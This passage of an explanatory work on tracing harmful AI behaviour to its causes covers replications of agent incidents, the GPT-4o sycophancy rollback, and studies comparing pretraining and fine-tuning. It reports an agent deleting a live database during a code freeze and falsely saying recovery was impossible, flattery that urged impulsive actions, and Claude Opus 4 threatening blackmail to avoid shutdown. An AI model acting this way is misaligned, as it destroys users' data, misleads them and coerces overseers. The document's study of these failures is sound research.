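| Harm needs the hazard | No behaviour causes the harm in the control | The reckless script does no harm there |
| Minimal difference | The two versions differ only in the hazard | Code compares their files, tools and prompts |
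| Natural path | Doing the task normally leads to the hazard | A model from another company walks through the task |
| Fidelity | Every element comes from the report or a primary source, or is a neutral default | Code and a reviewing model compare the build with the report |

A reconstruction that doesn't follow a natural path or match the report can still measure a real effect, but that effect may come from a different hazard than the one reported.

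### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, deleted a live database. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* records that the deletion happened during a code freeze and despite repeated instructions not to make changes. According to Fortune (2025), the agent told the user, Jason Lemkin, that restoring the data would not work, but he recovered it. Tom's Hardware reports that when Lemkin asked for reasons, the agent said, among other answers, that it had "panicked instead of thinking".

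Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones "to prevent this categorically". The fix suggests that development work could reach the live data, a hazard that is easier to test for than panic.

In the rebuilt version, the system prompt declares a code freeze, and a user reports that a demo application's search for executives is broken. According to a project file, the test and live versions share a database. The test setup recreates the table of executives, so an agent that runs the tests to check its fix wipes 1,206 live records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database.

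Wang and colleagues found that agents wiped the live records in about half of the incident sessions and none of the 15 control sessions. This supports the claim that the shared database was a cause of the data loss. However, the harmful command in the rebuild may not be the one the original agent used.

The comparison also reveals little about the agent's decision. An agent in the control can run exactly the same tests without deleting live records, because the tests never touch them. The shared database explains why the command was destructive, but not why the agent ran it during a code freeze. The controls' lack of harm is also partly a result of their design, since a valid control has to make the harm impossible. In rebuilt attacks, however, the suspected cause is text that the agent reads. The control replaces that text with neutral text of the same length, so the comparison does test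 what led to the action.

### What 108 replications found

Wang and colleagues built 108 replications of 96 incidents drawn from 253 collected reports. They ran five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, usually three times in each version. Agents caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of incident sessions, depending on the model, and in at most 1% of control sessions.

| Result of the main runs | Replications |
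|---|---|
| Supported: significantly more harm with the hazard | 32 |
| Suggestive: some harm, but too little for significance | 23 |
| Harm occurred, but no control was available | 2 |
| Not reproduced | 51 |

The researchers then returned to the 51 failures. Older or weaker models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, caused the harm in 23 of them without any change to the build. The researchers reproduced another 16 after changes such as giving the agent more turns or adding a detail of the original product that the report had left out. This brought the total reproduced to 96 of 108, the 89% in the paper's headline claim.

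That figure means that at least one model caused the harm at least once at some stage. The main runs alone give 57 of 108, or 53%, and only 30% met the statistical test. With only three runs per model, some real effects probably missed significance. On the other hand, repeatedly adjusting a scenario in search of a failure makes finding one more likely. Making the same changes to the controls guards against changes that would cause the harm by themselves, but not against changes that make the scenario more likely to elicit the harm than the original.

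The agents' failure rate depended heavily on the type of hazard. Malicious tools, or tools that had changed after approval, led to harm in 49% to 73% of incident sessions. High-impact actions that nobody had to confirm led to harm in 29% to 44%, and actions on the wrong file, account or database in 17% to 21%. Instructions hidden in untrusted text led to harm in 0% to 28%.

Seven replications, five of them rated as supported, had flawed controls that differed from the incident version in more than the hazard. As a check, another AI builder reconstructed 11 incidents from their records without seeing the first versions. The overall harm rates were close, at 11 of 30 sessions for the new builds and 11 of 33 for the old, but the two versions agreed on whether the incident repeated in only 6 of the 11 cases. Each build had few sessions, so chance explains some of the disagreement, but small choices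 by the builder probably matter too. The average across many replications is therefore more trustworthy than the verdict on any one of them.

### Why the agent took the harmful step

Wang and colleagues investigated the agent's decision by changing one element at a time and rerunning whole sessions. For each model, they chose 7 to 11 replications in which it had usually failed, so the failure rates before any change are much higher than in the main runs.

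| Change to the incident version | Harm rate across the five models |
|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
| Neutral note after each tool output | 83–98% |
| Note stating the hazard | 58–82% |
| Note stating the hazard and its consequence | 1 of 40 sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.6; up to 62% for the others |
| Rule repeated in the user's message | 67–80% |
| Safe way to do the task available but not mentioned | 67–100% |
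| Safe way named in the task | 17–60% |

For Replit, the full warning stated that the tests would drop the production database. The neutral note had the same length and position but left out the hazard. We needed it to test whether any interruption after a tool output makes an agent more careful. The neutral note barely changed the harm rate, so the warning's effect must have come from its content.

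A second test looked at individual sessions. The researchers took 208 sessions that had ended in harm and cut each one just before the first harmful step. The same model then chose that step again five times with the context unchanged and five times under each edit. An edit counted as identifying a cause if it met three requirements:

- the unchanged context led to harm in at least three of the five repeats
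- the edit at least halved the harm rate, and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap
- a neutral note of the same length in the same place did not have the same effect

With five repeats of each version, the intervals separate only if the harm falls from five in five to none in five, so an edit that only made the harm less likely would not pass this test.

At least one edit passed in 118 of the 208 sessions. The counts below overlap, because 62 sessions had several causes.

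| Edit that removed the harm | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Removing the task's request for the step, or pressure to take it | 63 |
| A warning in either the first or the last tool output | 53 |
| Repeating the rule in the user's message | 32 |
| Removing a third party's text, with no attacker involved | 21 |
| A warning in the first tool output, but not in the last | 19 |
| Removing an attacker's text | 13 |
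| A warning in the last tool output, but not in the first | 6 |

The most common cause was the task itself, which included a request for the step or pressure on the agent to take it. The second most common was the lack of a warning. One or both applied in 94 of the 118 sessions. The researchers label the second cause "never saw the hazard", which goes further than the evidence. The edit shows that a warning would have prevented the step, but that could also be true of an agent that had the relevant facts in its context and didn't infer the hazard from them. In a related analysis of 164 harmful sessions from two of the models, a judging model identified 64 in which an earlier tool output had already shown the hazard. The agent did not name the hazard before acting in any of the 164.

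That leaves 90 sessions. In 42 of them, the model repeated the harm in at least four of five reruns, and no edit helped, not even a warning just before the step. Another 14 were rare slips, where the model usually chose differently when rerun. The remaining 34 fit neither description. Some may have had causes too weak to detect in five reruns, or causes that could be removed only by combining two edits.

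Cutting the session at the harmful step can miss the decision that led to it, which may have come earlier. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a support agent that looks up an order, decides to give an improper refund, issues it and writes a polite confirmation. Issuing the refund is the visible mistake, but it follows almost mechanically from the decision one step before. If a coding agent has already written that it will run the tests next, repeating only that next step will likewise usually produce the same command.

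Shah instead goes back to each step in turn, lets the model choose again and runs the session to the end. This creates a different problem, because the model also makes every later choice again. Going back to the harmless order lookup gives the agent another chance to decide against the refund, so the lookup appears to matter. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which choosing again still significantly changes the outcome. The method found the right step in a small artificial example with a known answer, but real sessions are far more complex. Replaying a step also measures only how much the outcome depends on it, so the investigator still has to edit the context to find out what influenced the choice.

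*Tracing the Cascade* (2026) combines the two ideas for agents that do scientific work. It keeps everything before a suspect step unchanged, removes a false claim from that step and checks whether the agent then reaches the right answer.

### How much depends on the model

Wang and colleagues conclude that whether an incident repeats depends mostly on the environment and the task. Differences between replications explained 75% of the variance in harm rates, compared with 2% for differences between models. These figures can't show that training hardly matters.

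The 2% reflects only how the models' average harm rates differ. If one model always failed in the first of two scenarios and never in the second, and another model did the reverse, both would have an average harm rate of 50%. Differences between models would then explain none of the variance, even though swapping the models would change every result. Something like this happened in the real data, where the five models split on 39 of the 108 replications.

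Replit was one of the incidents on which the models differed. GPT-5.6-luna never wiped the database, even in 60 additional runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wiped it in one of three sessions in the researchers' own software, but in none of three in Anthropic's Claude Code, where it asked for permission because of the freeze. If a model wiped the records, its weights were a cause of the deletion relative to GPT-5.6-luna, just as the shared database was a cause relative to the control.

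The share of variance also depends on which models are compared. All five came from large developers in the same period, and all were trained to follow instructions and complete tasks with tools. If that training makes agents run tests without checking what the tests will delete, the flaw will appear in all five and contribute nothing to the differences between them. The 108 scenarios, by contrast, ranged from file deletion to cryptocurrency payments. A study that tested a hundred very different models on one scenario would probably attribute most of the variance to the models.

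Other results in the same work suggest that the weights matter a good deal. The surroundings stayed the same in the 23 replications that only older or weaker models reproduced, so the difference came from the model. Claude Sonnet 5.5, tested later, caused harm in 12% of incident sessions on 63 replications, compared with 15% to 35% for the original five models on the same set. It avoided the harm in five replications that at least four of the earlier models had failed. These comparisons can't separate the effects of pretraining, fine-tuning and size, because the models differ in all three.

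The original incidents are even harder to attribute because few reports name the model and its version. Reports also rarely include the system prompt, the earlier conversation or the tool output just before the harmful action, so ROGUE-AI fills these gaps with neutral defaults. Wang and colleagues therefore treat a supported replication as evidence that the incident can happen with the models they tested, not as a reconstruction of the original event. Their simulated environments may also misstate the risk of a real product, although in ten replications two commercial coding agents behaved much like the same models did in the researchers' software.

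A failed replication also does not show that a report is false. The researchers could not reproduce twelve incidents with any model. Seven of these involved destructive commands or cloud systems, and their reports described the harmful command but little of what led up to it. The researchers had to guess the missing context, and a different guess might have reproduced the harm.

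## Telling pretraining from fine-tuning

Suppose the pharmacy has lowered the temperature, rewritten its system prompt and removed the leaflets, and its chatbot still approves the two painkillers. A competitor's model receives the same input and warns against them. The difference between the two answers comes from the models' weights, but pretraining and fine-tuning both shaped those weights. Knowing which stage caused the error matters for the repair, because a developer can redo some fine-tuning far more cheaply than it can pretrain a new model.

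### Why training is hard to withdraw

Deleting a line from a prompt leaves the other lines unchanged, but removing part of training changes every later step, because each step adjusts the same weights and the next starts from the result. If a developer left out some pretraining documents about painkillers, every later step would start from slightly different weights and change them by slightly different amounts. To remove a stage properly, the developer has to repeat all the training that came after it.

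Training language models from scratch to test the effect of one kind of text takes a lot of computing. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining*, using models that were small by commercial standards. Each run took about 20,000 hours on H100 chips, or more than two years on a single chip.

Training also uses random numbers, for instance to set the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data produce somewhat different models. If a chatbot behaves better when retrained without one stage, the reason may be the missing stage or random variation between runs. Telling which requires several runs of each version.

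Some stages can't sensibly be left out, because a network without pretraining can't write sentences, and one without fine-tuning tends to continue the customer's text instead of answering it.

Investigators therefore mostly use substitutes. The table ranks them by how directly they bear on the model customers used. Retraining is the best way to isolate one stage, but it ranks fourth because it produces a model nobody has used.

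| Test | What the investigator compares | What stays unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | The updated system and the version before it | Which change in the update mattered |
| Checkpoint comparison | Copies of the model saved between stages | Whether an earlier stage prepared the change |
| Base against tuned model | The model before and after all fine-tuning | Which part of the fine-tuning mattered |
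| Retraining without a stage | The original model and a new one that skipped the stage | Whether chance explains the difference, unless there are several runs |
| Estimated retraining | The original model and a calculated alternative | How far off the calculation is |

### Rolling back an update: GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, and according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours.

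OpenAI's short first account of the failure, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed it to too much attention to short-term feedback. The longer account of 2 May described an update that combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also noted that users' stored memories sometimes made the flattery worse, but had no evidence that they did so broadly.

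The rollback is good evidence that something in the update made the model flatter users more often than the previous version did. It also points to fine-tuning, since OpenAI describes each of these updates as involving new post-training, but it can't show how much pretraining contributed.

Even as a withdrawal test, the rollback was imperfect because the prompt had changed the night before, and some of the improvement may have come from the new prompt. The company could separate the effects of the weights and the prompt by running both versions of the weights under both prompts. Neither account gives harm rates.

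The rollback also doesn't identify the responsible change, because it removed the feedback reward, the memory changes and the fresher data all at once. OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery at the time, so a change could have made the model more flattering and still looked beneficial, especially as users in the trial seemed to like the result. Some expert testers, however, had reported that the model felt slightly off. The missing test weakens the idea that the changes did harm only in combination, which rests partly on each having looked beneficial alone.

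To find out, OpenAI could train versions that leave out different changes. Three changes give eight combinations, including none and all three. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment", which seems about right. If several changes acted together, working out how much each contributed is a separate problem.

### Comparing saved checkpoints

Developers usually save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Running the same prompts on each checkpoint shows when a behaviour appeared.

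OpenAI used a version of this method when it tracked how often goblins appeared during training with and without the Nerdy prompt. The case also shows that a training stage can affect later models after it has been withdrawn. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions fell in the model then in use. But GPT-5.5, which never launched with that personality, mentioned goblins more than its predecessor had. A search of its fine-tuning data found many examples containing the words. According to OpenAI, earlier models had written goblin-filled answers under the old reward, and some of those answers became training examples. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. An investigator who looked only at GPT-5.5's own rewards could have missed where the behavior began.

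Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, compared checkpoints to study how misleading cues affect models' answers to multiple-choice questions. The cue could be a user's claim to believe that a wrong answer is right, an irrelevant fact, worked examples with wrong answers, or a fake earlier reply from the model. A model "flips" if it answers correctly without the cue but gives the wrong answer the cue favours when the cue is included.

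The developer of OLMo 2, an open model, has published the model's checkpoints. When a cue was added to questions the pretrained model could answer without one, the model changed its answer on 5.3% of them. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, that figure was 57.7%. The later stages changed the model's internal response to the cues much less. So in this one model, most of the susceptibility to cues appeared during supervised fine-tuning.

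A behaviour can appear at a later stage of training than its causes, though. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly pretrained model with about a billion weights. They trained each copy on a different kind of text for the last 500 million tokens of pretraining, about 1% of the total, and then gave all six the same fine-tuning. One copy finished pretraining on ordinary web text, and another on safety text, which contained harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts.

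After supervised fine-tuning, the web copy and the safety copy refused harmful requests about equally often. Both then went through direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The web copy's refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points and the safety copy's by 24.0.

An investigator with only the web copy's checkpoints would see refusals fall during preference training and blame that stage. Preference training did reduce refusals compared with skipping it, but a different ending to pretraining would have prevented about a quarter of the loss. No test of refusals just before preference training would have revealed this. The safety text protected the model only when it came last. The effect also appeared in a second model family, but it shrank to almost nothing when the final text was a much smaller fraction of the pretraining, so it may be minor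 in models that train on trillions of tokens.

### Comparing the base model with the tuned one

Many developers release only two checkpoints, the pretrained or "base" model and the finished one. Gupta and colleagues compared such pairs in five model families, giving both models in each pair identical prompts so that only the weights differed.

| Model family | Flips by the base model | Flips by the tuned model | Base as a share of tuned |
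|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | About 5,950 | 0.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | About 5,220 | 1.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | About 5,630 | 1.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | About 7,150 | 3.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,580 | About 3,680 | 152% |

In four of the five families, the base model almost never followed the cues. The counts may exaggerate the difference, because a model can flip only on questions it answers correctly without the cue, and base models may answer fewer questions correctly. Base models may also miss the cue because they handle prompts laid out for a chatbot badly. Still, neither problem looks big enough to explain the gap.

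A base model might register a cue internally without acting on it, so the researchers also examined the models' internal activity, which they recorded as a long list of numbers just before each answer. They averaged these lists over the cases where the tuned model flipped, did the same for the cases where it resisted, and took the difference, which is a direction in the space of possible activity. Subtracting that direction while the tuned models were answering corrected 7% to 20% of the flipped answers, while subtracting a random direction of the same strength corrected fewer than 5%. The direction therefore has some causal effect on the answer.

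Next, the researchers gave the base models the same prompts and checked whether their activity also distinguished the questions on which the tuned model flipped from those on which it resisted. The flipped questions may just be harder, which could itself produce a difference, so the researchers subtracted the result for the same questions without cues. A weak signal remained. Gupta and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning amplified the direction three- to fivefold. This estimate is rough because they corrected the base models' figure for question difficulty but not the tuned models'. The signal in the base models was clearest when the cue was a user stating a belief, so pretraining may already teach a model to notice an explicit suggestion.

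Qwen is the awkward case, because its base model flipped more often than its tuned one. Qwen's developers had used earlier tuned models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it, which may be why, though nobody has tested this. If so, comparing the two models would correctly trace the flipping to Qwen's pretraining, but the behavior would have originated in the earlier models' fine-tuning.

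All the models in this study had 7 to 9 billion parameters and answered with a single letter. In a pilot where models reasoned first, the internal direction was much weaker, so the findings may not apply to models that reason before answering.

Other tools compare two models without testing for a particular behaviour. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for tokens to which the tuned model gives higher scores than the base model does. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) uses only the change in the weights, and finds that in four models of 7 to 8 billion weights this change reflects how strongly fine-tuning rewarded compliance with harmful requests. These tools are useful for deciding what to test, but they can miss the change that matters. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), two methods correctly found that one tuned model gave harmful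 advice, but both missed that another had learned to assume its user was a woman. They instead reported, correctly, that the second model's answers had become shorter and less detailed.

### Cross-tuning

Cross-tuning, which swaps fine-tuning data between models, can show whether a result depends on the particular base model, which comparing one base model with its tuned version can't. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two collections of instructions with answers, Tulu-2 and Flan. They ran each combination with three different random seeds, which gave twelve models.

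They then measured 32 cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgment that psychologists study in people. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked in one prompt what share of something to allocate, and in another they first asked whether the share should be more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between the average answers, scaled to run from −1 to 1. Each model gets a list of 32 scores, and the researchers can calculate how far apart any two lists are.

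If the fine-tuning data determines the biases, models with the same data should have similar lists. If pretraining does, models with the same base should. The silhouette score measures how well a grouping fits. For each model, let *a* be its average distance to the others in its group and *b* its average distance to the models in the other group. The score is the average over all the models of

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

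A score near 1 means tight, separate groups, and a score near 0 means that the groups overlap.

| Grouping | Silhouette score | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |
| By fine-tuning data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| By pretrained model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |

Grouping by pretrained model fit best and was the only one of these groupings to pass the significance test. It did as well as a standard algorithm that searched for the best two groups. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that the biases come mainly from pretraining and that instruction data adjusts them only slightly.

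The comparison is better evidence that pretraining matters more than fine-tuning than that the biases come "mainly" from pretraining. The silhouette score was low, at 0.104. Models with the same base were only about 11% closer to one another than to the rest, so most of the variation between models is unrelated to which base they share. Some of it is chance, since certain biases were close to zero with one seed and much higher with another. The fine-tuning data also had a significant effect when the researchers compared individual scenarios instead of averages for each bias.

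The design may also favour pretraining. To save money, the researchers used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights instead of all the original ones, and they cut the Flan collection from 15 million examples to 350,000. Lighter fine-tuning changes the base model less. The two base models also differ in size and architecture, so "pretraining" here covers more than their training text. However, the pattern also held for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fully fine-tuned, which makes it less likely that the shortcuts explain the result.

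### Do the two studies conflict?

Their conclusions sound opposed. One attributes biased answers mainly to pretraining, the other largely to fine-tuning. But they use different reference configurations, and both can be right. Suppose the pharmacy could build its chatbot from either of two pretrained models and fine-tune it on either of two datasets, with these rates of wrong approval:

| | No fine-tuning | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
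|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model A | 1% | 10% | 12% |
| Pretrained model B | 1% | 60% | 57% |

An investigator who compares each base model with its tuned versions will blame fine-tuning, because almost no wrong approvals occur without it. One who compares only the four tuned models will blame pretraining, because switching the base model changes the rate of wrong approvals by about 50 percentage points, while switching the fine-tuning data changes it by 2 or 3.

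Something similar happened with belief bias in the cross-tuning work. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Before fine-tuning, both base models scored close to zero, with OLMo at 0.04 and T5 at −0.03. After fine-tuning on their usual data, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the data, most OLMo versions stayed negative and most T5 versions stayed positive. Fine-tuning brought out the bias, but the base model largely determined its direction.

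So the studies mostly address different questions. Gupta and colleagues compare models with and without fine-tuning, while Itzhak and colleagues compare models fine-tuned on different sets of instructions. Their findings may still conflict on how much fine-tuning can do. Tulu-2 and Flan both teach a model to follow instructions, and a dataset designed to make models resist misleading cues might have had a much larger effect. The studies also used different models and tested mostly different biases. Testing cross-tuned models with the misleading cues would give a fairer comparison.

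### Retraining without a stage

Tice and colleagues repeated pretraining with different data, which most investigators can't afford to do. They suspected that models misbehave partly because their training data contains so many descriptions of misbehaving AI. To test this, they built four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out, which removed about 9% of the documents. For the other two, they added roughly 1% invented documents to the ordinary text, showing AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

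Each model then answered thousands of questions that offered a choice between an acceptable action and a harmful but tempting one, such as secretly making a successor loyal to itself. The questions came in two sets, and the invented documents covered situations like those in the first set but not those in the second.

| Pretraining text | Harmful choices, situations covered by the documents | Harmful choices, other situations |
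|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

This is a real withdrawal test of pretraining text, and filtering out the suspected cause lowered the harm rate by 14 and 18 percentage points. The filter also removed neutral and favourable writing about AI, so the drop can't be attributed solely to removing stories about bad AI. The error bars cover only variation in prompt wording, not variation between training runs with different seeds.

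Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same fine-tuning, which narrowed the gap between the ordinary model and the one with good examples but did not close it. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model still chose the harmful action 34% of the time, and the one with good examples chose it 9% of the time.

The model pretrained with bad examples made the most harmful choices before fine-tuning, but fewer than the ordinary model afterwards. Perhaps a model that has seen clear examples of bad behaviour is easier to train out of it. Testing only the base models would have wrongly suggested that those examples made the finished model more harmful. An investigator who retrains a model without some of its pretraining data therefore has to repeat the fine-tuning too.

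### Estimating the result without retraining

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, try to calculate what retraining would have produced. They ask how the model would behave if the updates from one stage had never happened. If $\theta$ is the final set of weights and $\theta_{-S}$ is what the weights would have been without stage *S*, the effect of the stage on input *x* is

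$$\tau_S = \gamma(x,\theta) - \gamma(x,\theta_{-S})$$

$\gamma$ is any measure of the model's behaviour. In the experiments, it is the log-probability that the model gives to a particular answer. This τ is the same kind of difference as before, but in log-probability rather than harm rate.

Finding $\theta_{-S}$ exactly would require retraining, so they approximate it. Every training step *t* in the stage moved the weights a little. Later steps then stretched, shrank or redirected that movement, because a model with different weights would have learned slightly different things from the same later examples. The method follows each movement through the rest of the training to find what was left at the end, $E_t$. It then multiplies this by the gradient of $\gamma$, which gives the change in behaviour for a small change in each weight, and adds up the results:

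$$\hat{\tau}_S = \sum_{t \in S} \nabla_\theta \gamma(x,\theta)^{\top} E_t$$

This sum is the accountability attribution score, or AA-Score. In an imaginary model with one weight, a step in the stage might raise the weight by 0.2. If each of the next ten steps shrinks that difference by a tenth, about 0.07 is left. If the log-probability of the wrong approval rises by 5 for every unit of weight, the step's score is about 0.35, which means the step made the wrong approval about 1.4 times as likely. Real models have billions of weights, but the developer needs to calculate each $E_t$ only once and can then reuse it for any output.

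Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a Gemma 3 model to recognise toxic comments. In the training data, comments that mention race, gender or religion are more often toxic, so a model can learn to treat such a mention as evidence of toxicity. The researchers split the fine-tuning into ten stages and scored each for its effect on how well the model predicted the mention of a group. Eight stages raised this measure and two lowered it. When they retrained the model without the three highest-scoring stages, it relied less on group mentions. When they left out the two stages with negative scores instead, it relied on them more. Both results were as expected from the scores.

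A further test divided training into three stages with different data and compared the scores with the results of actual retraining. The correlations for the three stages were 0.86, 0.98 and 0.97 for the comments, but only 0.55, 0.70 and 0.84 for a model that identified blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Correlation also doesn't measure scale, so scores that were always double the correct value would still have a correlation of 1.

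These results are encouraging, but the task was narrower than the one an investigator usually faces. The Gemma model judged toxic text rather than writing it. All ten stages were parts of fine-tuning, so the toxicity test doesn't show that the method can divide responsibility for a harm between pretraining and fine-tuning.

There are also mathematical reasons to expect trouble with pretraining. The method is a first-order approximation, which treats the effect of a change as a straight line. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the error is at most

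$$\frac{L_\gamma D_S^2}{2}\, e^{2\eta\Lambda(K-\min S)}$$

$D_S$ is the total size of the movements made during the stage, and $K-\min S$ is the number of steps from the start of the stage to the end of training. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each step, $\Lambda$ reflects how unstable the training is, and $L_\gamma$ reflects how sharply the relationships curve. The bound quadruples when $D_S$ doubles, and it grows exponentially with $K-\min S$. Pretraining starts at the first step and makes very large changes, so both quantities make its bound large. The method should work best for a short, late round of fine-tuning.

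A straight line also misrepresents steps that act jointly, just as leave-one-out scores did for the two leaflets.

The method requires a record of how the weights changed throughout training, which outsiders don't have. Its cost is another obstacle, and it is still unclear whether it works on large models. On an image model, it was worse at picking out poisoned examples when the researchers spread them evenly through training. Tracing an output to particular documents requires more fine-grained methods.

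### Why Claude threatened blackmail

Anthropic faced the choice between pretraining and fine-tuning with a more alarming behaviour. In a fictional test, an AI model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that the engineer is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened blackmail in up to 96% of runs. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations:

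- the training meant to make Claude behave well had accidentally rewarded such conduct
- other training, such as training for skills, had spilled over into bad behaviour
- safety training had not covered situations like this, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining

They now think the last explanation is largely right. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat without tools, while the blackmail test has the model act as an agent that reads and sends emails. They think the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it the way science fiction often would.

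In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This fits the idea that safety training had tied good behaviour to the Claude character without changing the model's general expectations about AI. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes a scaled-down rerun of the fine-tuning on a smaller model. The rate of misbehaviour fell slightly and soon levelled off, whereas it should have risen if the safety training had been rewarding blackmail.

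The researchers also tried to change the expectations directly. They trained a base model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AI characters who behave well, none of them about blackmail, and then applied ordinary chat training. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and models trained this way kept their advantage through later reinforcement learning.

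The case against accidental rewards is fairly strong, but the case against spillover from skills training is weaker, because the scaled-down rerun focused on alignment data and the later reinforcement learning used only tasks aimed at harmlessness. A more direct check would be to leave the coding and other skills training out of Claude 4's fine-tuning and rerun the blackmail test. Kutasov and colleagues say Anthropic routinely makes that kind of comparison when it suspects a particular training task.

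The success of the stories doesn't prove that science fiction caused the blackmail, because a fix can work without targeting the source of the problem. Editing Grok's prompt, for example, fixed a problem that came from search results. Enough good examples might outweigh a bad habit from any source. Fine-tuning could also repair the behaviour: when the researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which it advised people about ethical dilemmas, its average rate of misbehaviour on three such tests fell from 22% to about 1%. The filtering experiment by Tice and colleagues is better evidence that text about AI in pretraining can have this kind of effect, though it used much smaller models and multiple-choice questions.

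Anthropic's conclusion includes two causes. The gap in fine-tuning caused the blackmail if the comparison is with a Claude whose safety training had included agents with tools, and pretraining caused it if the comparison is with a Claude that had read different stories. Anthropic could act on either comparison, and it changed both the documents and the later training. It reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has passed the blackmail test without making a threat. But Haiku 4.5 had trained on scenarios much like the test, so its perfect score is weaker evidence that the underlying tendency has gone. Sonnet 4.5 had also trained on such scenarios and had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 and later models in situations very different from the test.

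## Tracing a behaviour to particular training data

Suppose the pharmacy's developer has traced the wrong approval to a round of fine-tuning on 50,000 sample conversations. Dropping the whole round would probably remove the error, but the model would also lose everything useful it learned there. The developer would rather find the few hundred conversations that taught the model to approve such combinations and leave out only those.

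### Leaving examples out and retraining

Training examples caused an output if the model would have produced it less often, or not at all, without them. The standard test is to retrain the model without those examples, change nothing else and compare the harm rates. This again measures τ, with the examples as the candidate cause. Another model, retrained with the same number of randomly chosen examples removed instead, serves as the neutral edit.

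Choosing which training examples to leave out is hard because removing one conversation in 50,000 rarely makes a visible difference, especially when others teach the same mistake. The developer therefore has to test groups of examples, and there are far too many possible groups to try. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bergson* that computing exact Shapley values for *n* training examples would take $2^n$ training runs.

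Chance differences between training runs also blur the comparison. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the error of any prediction into two parts. If $f$ is what a retrained model does and $\hat f$ is the prediction, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f)$$

A better method can shrink the first term, but no method that looks only at the data can predict the variance, which comes from random starting weights and the random order of the examples. Ilyas and Engstrom remove the variance by holding the starting weights and the order fixed. They therefore measure how the data affected one particular model, rather than how such data affects models on average. This is usually the right measurement for investigating an incident, because the customers all used the same model. The average is more useful for cleaning the data before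 the next training run.

### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the effect of leaving an example out without any retraining. Imagine that every training example has a dial, set to 1, that controls how much it counts. Turning one dial down a little would change the final weights a little, and the new weights would change the output. Let $f$ be the model's loss on the recorded answer, which is high when the model finds that answer unlikely. The influence of training example $z$ is

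$$I(z) = \nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta, z)$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient of the example's loss, $\nabla_\theta \ell$, measures how that loss changes with each weight. The Hessian, $H$, measures how sharply the average training loss curves. In directions where it curves sharply, moving the weights raises the average loss more, so the same gradient shifts them less. Multiplying by $\nabla_\theta f$ converts this shift into a change in the output. Dividing the resulting score by the number of training examples estimates the effect of removing this one.

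An imaginary model has one weight and 1,000 training examples. The curvature is 2, the example's gradient is −4 and the gradient for the wrong approval is −5, so the score is (−5) × ½ × (−4) = 10. Dividing by 1,000 gives 0.01, which is how much removing the example should raise the loss on the wrong approval. That rise makes the answer about 1% less likely. With a curvature of 20, the effect would be a tenth as large.

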